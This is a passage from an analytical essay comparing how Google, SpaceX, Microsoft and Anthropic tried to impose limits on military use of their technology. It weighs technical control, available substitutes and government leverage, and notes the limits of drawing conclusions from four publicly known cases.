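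### Comparing the four cases

| | Google, 2018 | SpaceX, 2022–23 | Microsoft, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes available | Several companies | None comparable | Amazon and other clouds | None on classified networks at first; at least two models within months |
| Supplier's technical control | Could stop work; control over delivered tools unclear | Could cut coverage by area immediately | Could disable accounts immediately | Could only withhold new versions |
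| Ability to see misuse | Knew the project's purpose; view of later use unclear | Could see where terminals were active, but probably not each one's purpose | Could see storage and service use; chose not to inspect content | Could not see prompts |
| Government's power to punish | Could withhold other work; no penalty reported | Ukraine had little; the US had large contracts but needed SpaceX | Israel could move its business; no penalty reported | Strong, and used: loss of defense work and a security designation |
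| What the limit changed | Supplier only | Military conduct, for a time | Probably only the supplier of some services | Supplier; no known change in conduct |

Only SpaceX clearly changed what a military did. It was also the only supplier with both immediate technical control and a customer that had no alternative. Microsoft had what Lawfare called a "kill switch", but its customer could move the data. Anthropic's customer had no replacement ready at first, but the company could not interrupt the model already in use. This suggests that a supplier needs both advantages to enforce a limit against an unwilling military.

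Other explanations fit the four cases. Perhaps Ukraine gave way because it was weak, and a stronger government would have found a way to make SpaceX restore the service. Ukraine was receiving much of its service as a gift and could do little to punish SpaceX, whereas the Pentagon could threaten most of Anthropic's defense business. But even the United States was cautious with SpaceX, with which it had about $22 billion in contracts. When Musk and President Trump fell out in 2025, Trump threatened those contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts but then withdrew the threat.

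The Starlink case also supports Emil Michael's main worry. Soldiers lost their communications during an offensive without knowing why, apparently because Musk had made his own judgment about the risk of nuclear war. Some senior US officials shared his fear, so the judgment was not absurd, but he had not been elected to make it. Anthropic published its two limits in advance and could not have caused a similar blackout. SpaceX, which had that ability, is now one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified AI. The Pentagon could fairly answer that SpaceX has accepted its terms and that the 2022 restrictions applied to a foreign military outside any Pentagon contract.

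Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the companies did different things: leaving a project, cutting coverage, enforcing standard terms and negotiating a contract. It is also hard to know what each military would have done without the restrictions. The Pentagon said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic wanted to prohibit, so the absence of any visible change there is weak evidence about how strong the limit was.

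These cases are also probably unrepresentative, because they are known through employees, journalists or officials who made them public. A limit that a military quietly obeys produces no protest or lawsuit, so public disputes may exaggerate how often limits fail. But a company that privately drops a restriction to win a contract also leaves little trace. For example, Anthropic's offers of exceptions for missile defense and drone swarms became public because Michael described them once the two sides were fighting in public. If they had reached a deal, outsiders might never have learned of the offers.
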